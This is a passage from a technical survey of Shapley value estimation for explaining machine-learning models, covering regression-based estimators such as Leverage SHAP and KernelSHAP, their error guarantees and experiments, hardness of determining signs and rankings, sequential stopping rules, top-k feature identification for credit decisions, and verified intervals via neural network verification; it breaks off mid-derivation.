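With 12 features and 480 calls, the algorithm takes all 24 sets of sizes 1 and 11, and about 50 sets of each size in between. It draws the number of pairs for each size from a binomial distribution and then constructs that many random sets, so it doesn't have to list all the sets.

In their Theorem 1.1, Musco and Witter prove that for a constant $\delta$ about

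$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

model calls are enough, up to a constant factor, for the weighted squared error of the fit to be at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the smallest possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term ensures that the sampled rows determine all the coefficients reliably. The second limits the error that arises because the game isn't exactly a sum. It grows with $1/\delta$ rather than $\ln(1/\delta)$ because the proof uses Markov's inequality, much as the Chebyshev count did for permutation sampling.

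### From the fit to the Shapley values

A nearly optimal fit is useful only if its coefficients are close to the Shapley values. Because $A^\top A$ is $1/n$ times a projection, any vector with the correct sum satisfies

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 = n \times \big(\text{its weighted squared error} - \text{the smallest possible}\big).$$

Theorem 1.1 bounds the total squared error by $\varepsilon R$, where $R$ is $n$ times the smallest possible weighted squared error. Corollary 4.1 expresses this bound relative to the true vector, as $\varepsilon\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest weighted squared error divided by the part of the game that a sum of feature effects explains, after subtracting the equal shares. It is 0 if the game is exactly such a sum.

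The factor $\gamma$ is large when the sum fits the game badly. It is also large when the Shapley values are nearly equal, because little remains to explain after subtracting the equal shares. For $x_1 + x_2x_3$, $R$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 3 and the squared length of the true vector is 1.5. The corollary allows a total squared error of $4.5\varepsilon$, nine times the bound $\varepsilon R = 0.5\varepsilon$ from the proof. If all Shapley values are equal, $\gamma$ is undefined, but the bound $\varepsilon R$ still holds.

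### The single-coalition game again

Corollary 4.1 guarantees relative accuracy for the whole vector with few model calls only when $\gamma$, the ratio of the unexplained part of the squared outputs to the explained part, is small. It is therefore consistent with the fact that relative accuracy for each feature cannot be guaranteed in the worst case. For example, the single-coalition game with a hidden set of 10 features out of 20 has only one non-zero output. A sum of feature effects can explain only 1/184,756 of that output's square, a fraction equal to the row's leverage score. The unexplained part is 184,755 times as large, so $\gamma = 184{,}755$.

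Returning 0 for every feature has a total squared error of exactly $\sum_i\phi_i^2$, so the corollary gives a better guarantee only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/184,755. The second term of the sample size, $n/(\varepsilon\delta)$, is then more than $20 \times 184{,}755 \approx 3.7$ million for any $\delta$ below 1, and the constant factor in the proof is larger than 1. The game has only $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sets, so the guarantee requires more calls than the exact calculation.

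With 2,000 calls, Leverage SHAP includes the hidden set in about one run in 1,600. In the other runs, every sampled output and every estimate is 0. These estimates still satisfy Theorem 1.1 for any practical $\varepsilon$, because their weighted squared error is 0.0005% above the minimum.

### A guarantee for KernelSHAP

Musco and Witter's theorem covers their own sampling method. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proves similar bounds for a family of estimators that includes KernelSHAP. According to Chen and colleagues, these are the first theoretical guarantees for KernelSHAP.

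There are two ways to use a sample of rows. One is to solve the regression on the sample, as KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP do. The other is to estimate each Shapley value directly, as unbiased KernelSHAP does. This works because the simple form of $A^\top A$ makes each Shapley value a fixed weighted sum of the outputs on all sets, which a random sample can estimate. For direct estimation, the number of sets needed grows with the size of the outputs. For regression, it grows only with what is left after the best additive fit, plus a term of order $n \log n$ (or $n\log^2 n$ for KernelSHAP) that keeps the sampled problem stable. Regression therefore has no error on an exactly additive game, while the direct estimate is still noisy.

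The theorem hides its constants, but they can be read off the proof. If sets are drawn independently by leverage score, the total squared error is at most $\eta^2$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$m \ge \frac{8(n-1)R}{\delta\eta^2},$$

provided $m$ also meets a second condition, which takes fewer than 10,000 calls for 100 features and $\delta = 0.05$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that users can't compute quantities like $R$, because that would take the outputs on all sets. For outputs between 0 and 1, however, $R$ is at most $2(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{n-1})$. To see this, fit the equal shares, which are off by at most 1 on any set, and add up the weights. For 100 features the limit is 10.4.

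With that limit, a total squared error of at most $0.1^2$ takes about 16.4 million calls for 100 features and $\delta = 0.05$. Permutation sampling needs about 16.8 million calls to get every feature within 0.01. That is a stronger guarantee, because the regression bound lets a single feature be off by 0.1. The regression bound needs far fewer calls if the game is nearly additive. If a sum of feature effects is within 0.05 of the output on every set, $R$ is at most 0.026 and about 41,000 calls are enough, but a user can't verify this condition without checking every set.

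In the worst case, the bound for KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities is larger than the bound for leverage scores by a factor of order $\log n$, but for some games it is smaller by a factor of up to $n/\log n$. Chen and colleagues also propose sampling with the geometric mean of the two. Its bound is never worse than the one for leverage scores, up to a constant, and can be better by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$. All these bounds are for sets drawn individually. The SHAP library draws sets in complementary pairs, which Chen and colleagues study by experiment.

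### Measured errors

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets from the SHAP library, with 4 to 101 features. They explained ensembles of 100 decision trees of depth at most 4, because a fast algorithm computes exact Shapley values for tree models and they could measure every error against those values. Across budgets from $5n$ to $160n$ calls, Leverage SHAP had on average half the squared error of the library's optimized KernelSHAP, excluding cases where the budget covered every set. The improvement was greatest on small problems. On the four largest datasets, where estimation matters most, the ratio of the two errors averaged 0.65.

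Their variants show which parts of the algorithm matter. These are the average squared errors, as a fraction of the squared length of the true vector, on the largest dataset (Communities) with 1,010 calls:

| Estimator | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 0.118 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.026 |
| Optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | 0.023 |
| Permutation sampling in the SHAP library | 0.029 |
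| Leverage SHAP, unpaired | 0.067 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.014 |

Pairing cut the error by a factor of almost 5 with either set of probabilities, while switching to leverage scores cut it by a factor of less than 2. An error of 0.014 means the error vector is about 12% as long as the true vector. Sampling without replacement typically halved the error on small problems but made little difference on large ones.

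Computing $\gamma$ was feasible only for the four smallest datasets, with 4 to 12 features. The median was between 0.14 and 0.40, and three quarters of the explained inputs had a $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the total squared error is at most 4% of the squared length of the true vector. Experiments on artificial games with chosen values of $\gamma$ tested whether it is merely an artifact of the proof. The errors of all the regression estimators grew with $\gamma$. These results don't show how large $\gamma$ is for a neural network with many features. Unlike trees of depth 4, a network can contain interactions among more than four features.

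The code behind these results fixes the number of sets of each size in advance so that it makes exactly $m$ calls, whereas the algorithm in the theorem draws each number from a binomial distribution. The sets in the code are therefore not independent, and Musco and Witter state that their analysis doesn't directly apply to this version. They believe that the guarantee still holds but leave the proof to future work. A version with random counts had almost the same errors, but it also departs from the theorem on the two largest datasets, where the number of possible sets is too large for the integers it uses.

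Chen and colleagues ran similar tests with deeper trees, including on image data with 3,072 features. Regression usually beat direct summation, and the library's KernelSHAP generally ranked between the two. Leverage scores did slightly better than the other sampling probabilities, except in a game the researchers designed to favour the geometric mean.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes a new way to sample KernelSHAP's sets without replacement and uses the bootstrap to estimate the variance. The method performs about as well as the improved KernelSHAP in the shapr package.

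### Why pairing works

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain the effect of pairing by splitting the game into two parts. Write $S^c$ for the complement of $S$:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}.$$

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. If feature $i$ joins a set $S$ in some order, it joins the complement of $S \cup \{i\}$ in the reverse order. The even part is the same on a set and its complement, so the two changes in its value cancel.

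Once the constraint is removed, the rows for a set and its complement in a regression on complementary pairs are negatives of each other. Only the difference between their outputs then enters the solution, so the even part, which acts as noise without pairing, drops out.

This explains why pairing handles two-feature interactions exactly, as Mayer and Wüthrich proved for KernelSHAP. The product $x_2x_3$ is 1 only on sets that contain both features. Its odd part is $(x_2 + x_3 - 1)/2$, a sum of single-feature effects plus a constant, so the regression fits it exactly. By contrast, the majority vote of three features, for which reversed orders gave no new information, is entirely odd apart from a constant.

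So $\gamma$ can overstate the difficulty for a paired estimator. In the model $x_1 + x_2x_3$, $\gamma$ is 3, but the residual is entirely even, so a paired regression gets the exact values as soon as the sampled sets determine the coefficients. The single-coalition game remains hard even with pairing. Its odd part is 0.5 on the hidden set and −0.5 on the complement, and the earlier calculation, restricted to the odd part, gives 92,377 instead of 184,755.

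### Noisy value functions

Estimates of $v(S)$ from a few background examples are noisy. Musco and Witter simulated this by adding independent normal noise to every output of $v$, with standard deviations from 0.0005 to 1 and a budget of $10n$ calls. Leverage SHAP had the lowest error of the three main methods on every dataset up to a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.5 and above, the noise accounted for most of the error, and the optimized KernelSHAP had slightly lower error in some cases.

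A regression can't fit independent noise with a sum of feature effects, so the noise adds to $R$. For 100 features, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds about $10.4\sigma^2$. Drawing one new background example for each feature set makes the best use of a fixed number of calls, as with permutation sampling, because averaging several per set would reduce only this part of $R$. Using a fixed background set adds an error that sampling more feature sets can't reduce, and the simulation doesn't include it.

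### Surrogate models with a correction

A sum of feature effects is the simplest model we can fit to a game. We can instead fit a more flexible model $g$ whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute, such as an ensemble of decision trees, and report those values. They stay wrong even with unlimited samples if $g$ never matches the game.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) adds a correction to the regression estimate. Shapley values are additive across games, so if $g$ is a regression model fitted to the game $v$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g)$. The method computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by direct summation over sampled sets, using every model call for every feature. The variance depends on the squared difference between $v$ and $g$ instead of on $v$ itself.

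The correction is unbiased only if $g$ was fitted to other samples, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into $k$ parts. For each part, they fit a surrogate to the other parts and correct it using the part left out, then average the $k$ results. They prove that $k^2n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ calls keep the total squared error below $\varepsilon$ times a weighted squared error of the worst surrogate. They use $k = 10$ in their experiments, so the $k^2$ factor is 100. Without the split, the version with a linear surrogate is identical to Leverage SHAP.

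With trees as surrogates and $40n$ calls, the method (Tree MSR) had an average error 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP and 11 times lower than permutation sampling across eight datasets. For datasets with 30 or more features, the explained model was a random forest, which favours tree surrogates. But the advantage doesn't depend entirely on this, since for a neural network on the Adult dataset (12 features), Tree MSR's error was 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few samples, the trees fit poorly and Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP.

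Splitting the sample also makes it possible to calculate an error bound from the data, which is harder for a regression. Once $g$ is fixed, the correction for each feature is an average of independent terms, so Bernstein's inequality applies. Suppose that the attributions of 100 features must all be within 0.01 of their true values, with $\delta = 0.05$, and that the outputs of the model and the surrogate lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the surrogate's root-mean-square error is 0.05 on sets of every size, with or without the feature. If the held-out sets are drawn by leverage score, about 60,000 of them are enough, compared with about 280,000 calls for permutation sampling in the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both counts assume a known variance, and the empirical Bernstein bound needs more samples. With several folds, the bound applies to each fold separately.

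Fumagalli and colleagues combine surrogates with the odd part of the game. Their method, OddSHAP, fits trees to find the most important interactions and then runs a regression on odd terms alone. They compared eleven estimators on eight problems with about $100n$ calls each. Here are the mean squared errors of five of them on three of the problems:

| Estimator | DistilBERT language model, 14 features | Vision transformer, 16 features | NHANES health data, 79 features |
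|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 0.0035 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.00062 |
| Surrogate without correction | 0.00036 | 0.000046 | 0.00070 |
| Surrogate with correction | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.00024 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.000058 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight problems, but the corrected surrogate was more accurate on both transformers. The correction reduced the surrogate's error by a factor of 12 on the language model. These problems are small for language models, since 14 features have only 16,384 subsets.

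### Explanations from a trained network

All the methods so far start from scratch for each input. FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2022) instead trains a neural network to estimate all of an input's Shapley values in one step. Its training loss is KernelSHAP's squared error, averaged over random inputs as well as random sets. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) introduce ViaSHAP, a model that outputs one number per feature and predicts their sum. It trains on the prediction error plus a multiple of the same explanation loss, with its own predictions as the game. They report that its explanations are significantly more accurate than FastSHAP's on tabular data and images.

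Alkhatib and colleagues prove that ViaSHAP's attributions are the exact Shapley values of its predictions if the explanation loss reaches its global minimum. In practice, training doesn't reach that minimum, and it also has to balance the explanation loss against the prediction error.

The training loss is closely related to the error, though. For a single input, and for estimates with the correct sum,

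$$\text{loss} = \text{lowest possible loss} + \frac{\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}{2\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\right)}.$$

This is hard to use as a guarantee for two reasons. First, the lowest possible loss is unknown, and it isn't zero unless the game is exactly additive. A loss of 0.02 could come from perfect estimates of a game with strong interactions or from poor estimates of a simple one. Second, training minimises the average loss over inputs. With 12 features and an average loss only 0.0001 above the minimum, the estimates could be exact for 999 inputs out of 1,000 and have a total squared error of 0.6 for the remaining one. An unusual loan applicant is more likely to be that one, because a network typically does worse on inputs unlike its training data.

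Measuring the loss for the input in question, on new random sets, avoids averaging over inputs. Multiplying this loss by the denominator in the formula gives an upper bound on the total squared error. The bound can be far too high because it includes interactions. For $x_1 + x_2x_3$, the bound is 0.5 even if the estimates are exact.

The correction for surrogates works better. Summing the network's estimates over the features in a set gives a function whose Shapley values are those estimates. This function can serve as $g$, since the correction is unbiased for any $g$ chosen before drawing the sets. The result is an ordinary sampling estimate for that one input, and its variance is low if the network's estimates are good and the interactions are weak.

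## Signs and rankings of features

A lender that turns down a loan application often has to give reasons. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard practice under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of listing the few features that counted most against the applicant. Such a list depends only on the signs and order of the Shapley values, and both can be wrong even if every estimate is within a small tolerance of the true value. If income raised the score by 0.002 and the estimate is −0.001, the lender could name income as a reason for the refusal even though it helped the applicant.

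### Signs that are hard to determine

The DNF argument against relative error also applies to signs. In the formula $F \lor y$, explained at $y = 1$, the Shapley value of $y$ is 0 if $F$ is always true and positive otherwise. A fast algorithm with a sign guarantee could tell these cases apart, so NP would equal RP.

Telling a positive Shapley value from a negative one is as hard as telling a tiny positive value from 0. Suppose $F$ has $n$ variables and let $c = 2^{-(n+1)}/(n+1)$, so that any positive value of $y$ is at least $c$. Subtract $c \cdot y$ from the model's output. When missing features are set by fair coin flips, this lowers the Shapley value of $y$ by $c/2$. The new value is $-c/2$ if $F$ is always true and at least $c/2$ otherwise, so finding its sign decides whether $F$ is always true.

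The signs of Shapley values are easy to compute for monotone formulas, including those of Theorem 9, for which relative-error approximation is infeasible. Setting a variable to 1 never makes a monotone formula false, so a feature's Shapley value can't be negative if the feature is 1 in the explained input, and can't be positive if it is 0. The value is 0 only if the formula doesn't depend on the variable. The formula depends on the variable if the variable remains after deleting every term that contains all the variables of another term. The same reasoning applies to a credit model whose score never falls as income rises. With a fixed baseline, an income above the baseline can't have a negative Shapley value.

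The single-coalition game is hard for an algorithm that can only query the model. Features in the hidden set have positive Shapley values and all others have negative ones. With 100 features and a hidden set of 50, there are about $10^{29}$ candidate sets. Until the algorithm evaluates the hidden set, every output is 0, and a given feature is about as likely to be in the set as not. With $q$ queries and $N$ candidates, the algorithm therefore gets the feature's sign right with probability at most $\frac12 + q/N$. Reaching a probability of 3/4 takes at least $N/4$ queries, or about $2.5 \times 10^{28}$.

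### Which question each reduction makes hard

The DNF results assume that coin flips fill in the missing features. Marzouk and colleagues proved hardness for fixed baselines too, but their reductions don't all concern signs:

| Model | Value function | Hard question | Problem it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble with majority voting | Baseline | Is $\phi_i > 0$? | Satisfiability |
| Recurrent ReLU network with a yes/no output | Baseline | Is $\phi_i > 0$? | Can a given voter ever change a weighted vote? |
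| Sigmoid network | Baseline | Is $\phi_i$ above a given threshold? | Can a given voter ever change a weighted vote? |
| Recurrent ReLU network with a yes/no output | Interventional, independent features | What do the values sum to? | Does the network accept any input? |

The reduction for tree ensembles starts from a formula that is true when all $m$ of its clauses are true. Each clause gets a tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature $y$ is 1. Another $m - 1$ trees always vote 0, so the majority is 1 only if all $m$ clause trees vote 1. With a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, each set of the other features corresponds to one assignment of the variables. Adding $y$ to a set changes the output from 0 to 1 exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula, so the Shapley value of $y$ is positive if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't.

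In a weighted vote with weights 3, 3 and 1 and a quota of 6, the voter with weight 1 is powerless because it never changes the result. Detecting powerless voters is coNP-complete in general, although dynamic programming does it quickly if the weights are small whole numbers. A recurrent ReLU network can reproduce the vote exactly, so detecting a powerless voter means checking whether its Shapley value is above 0. A sigmoid network only approximates a yes/no result, so even a powerless voter can get a small non-zero value. This is presumably why the reduction for sigmoid networks needs a threshold above 0. That reduction shows that the size of a value is hard to determine, but it doesn't show whether the sign is also hard to determine.

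The reduction for interventional values uses the efficiency property. For an input that the network rejects, the Shapley values sum to minus the fraction of inputs that the network accepts. If the network accepts nothing, every value is 0; otherwise at least one is negative. An algorithm that found the correct signs of all features would therefore also determine whether the network accepts any input.

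### Comparing two features

A feature that the model ignores has a Shapley value of 0, so the sign of a feature's value can be found by comparing that feature with an ignored one. For general DNF formulas, comparing two features is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a value is positive. Monotone formulas need a separate hardness proof because their signs are easy to determine. Arenas and colleagues show in their Theorem 16 that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can decide which of two features has the larger value, even for monotone formulas with at most three variables per term.

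The proof uses a formula for the difference between two Shapley values:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\big].$$

It also uses the clique formulas from Theorem 9. Let $W(G)$ be the Shapley value of $y$ in $\theta(G) \lor y$, which is a weighted count of the cliques in the graph $G$. No fast algorithm can approximate $W(G)$ with a fixed relative error below 1 unless NP = RP. The proof shows that an algorithm for comparisons would produce such an approximation:

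1. Take two graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ with the same nodes, and build the formula $(\theta(G_1) \land y_1) \lor (\theta(G_2) \land y_2)$. Explain the input in which $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 0 and every node is 1.
2. If $y_1$ is known and $y_2$ isn't, only the $G_2$ part can be true, and vice versa. Inserting this into the difference formula gives $\phi_{y_1} - \phi_{y_2} = W(G_1) - W(G_2)$. Comparing the two features therefore shows which graph has the larger $W$.
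3. Let $G_1$ be the graph of interest. For $G_2$, use a graph $H_t$ with $t$ isolated nodes, in which the other $n - t$ nodes form one clique. Its value has a simple formula:

$$W(H_t) = \frac{1}{(t+1)\,2^{t+1}} + \frac{t(n+2)}{n(n+1)\,2^{n+1}}.$$

4. Compare $G_1$ with $H_2$, $H_3$ and so on until $W(G_1)$ is the larger of the two. Return the midpoint between the last two values of $W(H_t)$.

This is like weighing an object on a balance against a set of standard weights. For 30 nodes, $W(H_3)$ is about 0.0156 and $W(H_4)$ about 0.0063. If $W(G_1)$ lies between them, the midpoint of 0.0109 is off by at most 75%. The error never exceeds 5/6 of the true value, so it is below 1, and a fast comparison algorithm would imply NP = RP. (The formula that Arenas and colleagues print for $W(H_t)$ has a smaller second term, because it omits the isolated nodes from the count of all cliques. Correcting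 this does not affect the proof.)

Both features in this construction have Shapley values of at most 0 because both are 0 in the explained input. Only their order is hard to determine.

### The cost of certifying a sign

If the output is easy to evaluate and lies between 0 and 1, signs are hard to find only for values close to 0. After $m$ random orders, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of half-width $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/m}$ around the estimate. If the interval excludes 0, the sign of the estimate is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. The half-width shrinks to the size of the Shapley value after about

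$$m = \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\phi_i^2}$$

orders. For $\delta = 0.05$, this is 738 orders for a value of 0.1, 73,778 for 0.01 and 7.4 million for 0.001. The estimate is itself noisy, so the interval may still include 0 at that point. Four times as many orders are enough to exclude 0 with probability at least $1 - \delta$, whatever the distribution of the recorded changes. If their standard deviation is 0.1, about 850 orders usually suffice for a value of 0.1.

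The 7.4 million orders are a worst case. If a feature never lowers the output and has a Shapley value of 0.001, the variance of its recorded changes is at most 0.001. If the user knows this variance, about 12,300 orders are enough to get a half-width of 0.001 from Bernstein's inequality. If the user also knows that the feature can't lower the output, a single positive change proves that the value is positive, and 3,000 orders will include one with probability 95%.

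### Stopping as soon as the sign is clear

The formula for $m$ depends on the unknown Shapley value, so it can't be used directly to choose a sample size. Sampling until the ordinary interval excludes 0 is not a valid alternative, because that interval is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance, and each additional check is another chance of error. If the true value is 0 and the changes vary at all, a user who checks after every order will eventually see an interval that excludes 0. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) makes the same point about intervals from the central limit theorem and the bootstrap, and studies sequences of intervals that remain valid whenever sampling stops.

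A simple version checks only after 100, 200, 400 and so on orders, and allows the $k$-th check a failure probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, so the total is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a standard deviation of 0.1, it typically certifies the sign of a Shapley value of 0.1 after 1,600 orders and of 0.001 after 26 million. These counts are two to four times those given by the formula, but the user doesn't have to know the Shapley value in advance.

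To make all reported signs correct at once, divide $\delta$ by the number of features as well, as for the additive guarantee.

The order of two features can be certified in the same way, and the difference formula from the proof of Theorem 16 gives an efficient estimator. Its weights sum to 1, so the difference is an average of $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})$ over random sets $S$. Each sample draws a set size from 0 to $n-2$ at random, then a random set $S$ of that size without $i$ and $j$. For the earlier model $x_1 + x_2x_3$ and features 1 and 2, the sample is 1 if $S$ is empty and 0 if $S = \{3\}$, which averages to the correct 0.5. Each sample takes two model calls and lies between −1 and 1, so the formula for $m$ applies with the gap between the two Shapley values in place of $\phi_i$. For a gap of 0.01, this takes about 148,000 calls, compared with about 1.4 million to estimate the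 two features separately, each to within 0.005.

### Verifying a ranking after the fact

The pairwise test requires the user to choose the two features before looking at the estimates. Usually people first rank the features and then want to know whether the ranking is right. A valid test then has to account for the possibility that the top feature ranked first partly by luck. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) uses a test that conditions on that feature having ranked first. The test assumes that the estimates are independent and normally distributed with known variances.

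If the variances are equal, the test reduces to checking that the top two features differ by at least 1.96 standard errors, the usual two-sided 5% threshold, however many other features there are. A cruder method corrects for every pair of features. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, which raises the threshold to about 4.4 standard errors and requires five times as many samples.

Goldwasser and Hooker repeat the test for second place, third place and so on, and stop at the first failure. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the ranks verified before that are correct. A separate procedure verifies which features are in the top $K$, for a $K$ chosen in advance, but not their order. Sampling each feature separately makes the estimates independent, whereas KernelSHAP uses the same model outputs for all features. In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, the procedures remained valid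 and were somewhat conservative.

Goldwasser and Hooker also propose two algorithms that keep sampling until the top $K$ are verified. One of them, StableSHAP, calculates how many more samples it needs to separate features whose order is still unclear. On the Adult census data, its top five features were more stable across repeated runs than those from ordinary sampling with the same budget.

The other algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, uses Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. After each batch of samples, it computes how much more likely the data are if the observed order is correct than if it is wrong. With both error rates set to 5%, it accepts the order once this ratio reaches 19. Wald's guarantee covers two fully specified hypotheses, but SPRT-SHAP computes the ratio from the means that best fit the same data. If two features are exactly tied, the ratio eventually passes any threshold,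 so the 5% error rate doesn't hold for unlimited sampling.

### Finding the top k

A list of reasons doesn't need a full ranking of the features. Kariyappa and colleagues define a weaker target, a list of $k$ features that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all have Shapley values of at least $\phi_{(k)} - \varepsilon$, where $\phi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest value. When this holds, a feature outside the true top $k$ can appear on the list only if its value is at most $\varepsilon$ below $\phi_{(k)}$.

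Sampling until every feature's interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$ meets the target, but it wastes samples on features that are clearly in or out of the top $k$. If the estimates are 0.30 ± 0.08, 0.12 ± 0.01 and 0.05 ± 0.04, the top feature is already clear, because its lower limit of 0.22 is above the other upper limits. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore stop as soon as the lowest lower limit inside the provisional top $k$ is no more than $\varepsilon$ below the highest upper limit outside it. Until then, their SamplingSHAP@k samples only the two features with these limits. KernelSHAP@k uses the same stopping rule, but it can't sample features individually, because its regression estimates all of them together.

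They tested the methods on neural networks with five layers, trained on four credit datasets. For 56 to 100 rejected applicants per dataset, they looked for the four features that contributed most to the rejection, with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The baseline was an accepted applicant. Here are the average numbers of model calls, along with the number that would give exact values:

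| Dataset (features) | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP@k | SamplingSHAP | SamplingSHAP@k | All feature sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (11) | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 | 2,048 |
| UCI Credit Approval (15) | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 | 32,768 |
| HELOC (23) | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 | 8.4 million |
| German Credit (61) | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 | $2.3\times10^{18}$ |

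The savings are largest for the dataset with the most features. For the dataset with 11 features, evaluating every feature set takes fewer calls than any of the four methods and has no error.

The stated $\delta$ of one in a million isn't guaranteed. The algorithm checks its stopping rule after every round, but the proof uses intervals from the central limit theorem, which aren't valid under repeated checks. The normal approximation is also least reliable that far into the tail. Kariyappa and colleagues took the stopping rule from a bandit analysis that uses Hoeffding's inequality instead.

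The guarantee also doesn't cover the order within the list, although running the method for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on would recover that order. It doesn't cover signs either. If only three features counted against an applicant, a list of four must include one that didn't, so a lender needs to certify the signs as well.

*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) measures features in a correlated way, so part of the noise cancels when they are compared. The difference estimator above has the same advantage because both of its model calls use the same set $S$. In the paper's experiments, the methods that estimated all values well weren't necessarily good at finding the top $k$. Most of the regression estimators were compared by average squared error, which can therefore favour the wrong method for someone who needs a list of reasons.

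### Reporting "undetermined"

The hardness results concern algorithms that must give a sign for every feature. An algorithm that may also report "undetermined" avoids them. It computes an interval for each feature and reports a sign only if the interval excludes 0. For any model with bounded outputs, all the signs it reports are correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. An algorithm that always reports "undetermined" also meets this guarantee, so the tolerance has to be part of the report. If every interval contains the true value, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ ensures that every feature whose Shapley value is more than $2\varepsilon$ from 0 gets a sign.

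Suppose four features have estimated Shapley values of 0.12, 0.105, 0.004 and −0.03, each accurate to within 0.01. The first two features raised the score and the fourth lowered it. The third could have either sign, because its value could be anywhere from −0.006 to 0.014. The order of the first two is also undetermined, since their estimates differ by less than 0.02, but both rank above the other two. In the single-coalition game with 100 features, all 100 signs would be undetermined at any tolerance a user could achieve in practice.

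Intervals that network verification proves with certainty can be read in the same way. A sampling interval accounts only for the randomness in the sampling that produced it. If the software uses one fixed set of background rows, a verified sign or ranking holds for those rows but may not hold for the population. In the credit-default experiments of Hwang and colleagues, the top feature for one neural network often depended on the choice of rows.

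## Certified intervals from neural network verification

A sampling interval with $\delta = 0.05$ can miss the true Shapley value in up to one run out of 20. If the weights of a neural network are available, an algorithm can compute an interval that always contains the true value. VeriSHAP, introduced in *Verified SHAP* by David Boetius, Shahaf Bassan and their co-authors, does this with techniques from neural network verification. This field proves statements about a network's output over whole regions of inputs, for example that no small change to an image alters its label.

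Feature $i$'s Shapley value is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to the $2^{n-1}$ sets that lack it. VeriSHAP groups these sets, proves a lower and an upper bound on the marginal contribution in each group, and takes the weighted averages of the lower bounds and of the upper bounds to get an interval. The interval's midpoint differs from the Shapley value by at most half the interval's width, called the half-range.

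### Bounding many sets at once

VeriSHAP describes a set of features by a mask with one number per feature, 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it is missing. To cover many sets at once, it lets the numbers for undecided features take any value from 0 to 1. Bound propagation then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to get limits on the output. The ranges include fractional masks, which don't correspond to any set, so the limits can be wider than necessary but are never wrong.

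The network $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ equals the earlier model $x_1 + x_2x_3$ on zeros and ones. The input is again $(1,1,1)$ and the baseline is all zeros, so each feature's mask equals the value the network receives for that feature. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If all three masks are undecided, $x_2 + x_3 - 1$ is between −1 and 1, the ReLU is between 0 and 1, and the output is between 0 and 2.

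Interval arithmetic is less accurate for marginal contributions. With feature 2 known, the output is $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_3)$, which lies between 0 and 2. With feature 2 missing, it is $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_3 - 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges gives −1 to 2, although the true contributions are all 0 or 1. The range is too wide because the subtraction allows $x_1$ to be 0 in one output and 1 in the other.

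Linear bound propagation avoids this by tracking linear formulas instead of numbers. For $x_3$ between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x_3)$ is $x_3$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_3 - 1)$ is 0. The difference is therefore $(x_1 + x_3) - x_1 = x_3$, which lies between 0 and 1. The limits become loose only when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, because the method then has to replace the ReLU with one straight line above it and another below.

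### Splitting the sets and weighting the parts

If the interval is too wide, VeriSHAP picks a part and an undecided feature $j$, and splits the part into the sets that include $j$ and the sets that exclude it. Suppose a part has $s$ decided features, of which it includes $r$. Its weight is the probability that, in a random order, the included features all come before $i$ and the excluded ones all come after it:

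$$\frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!} = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

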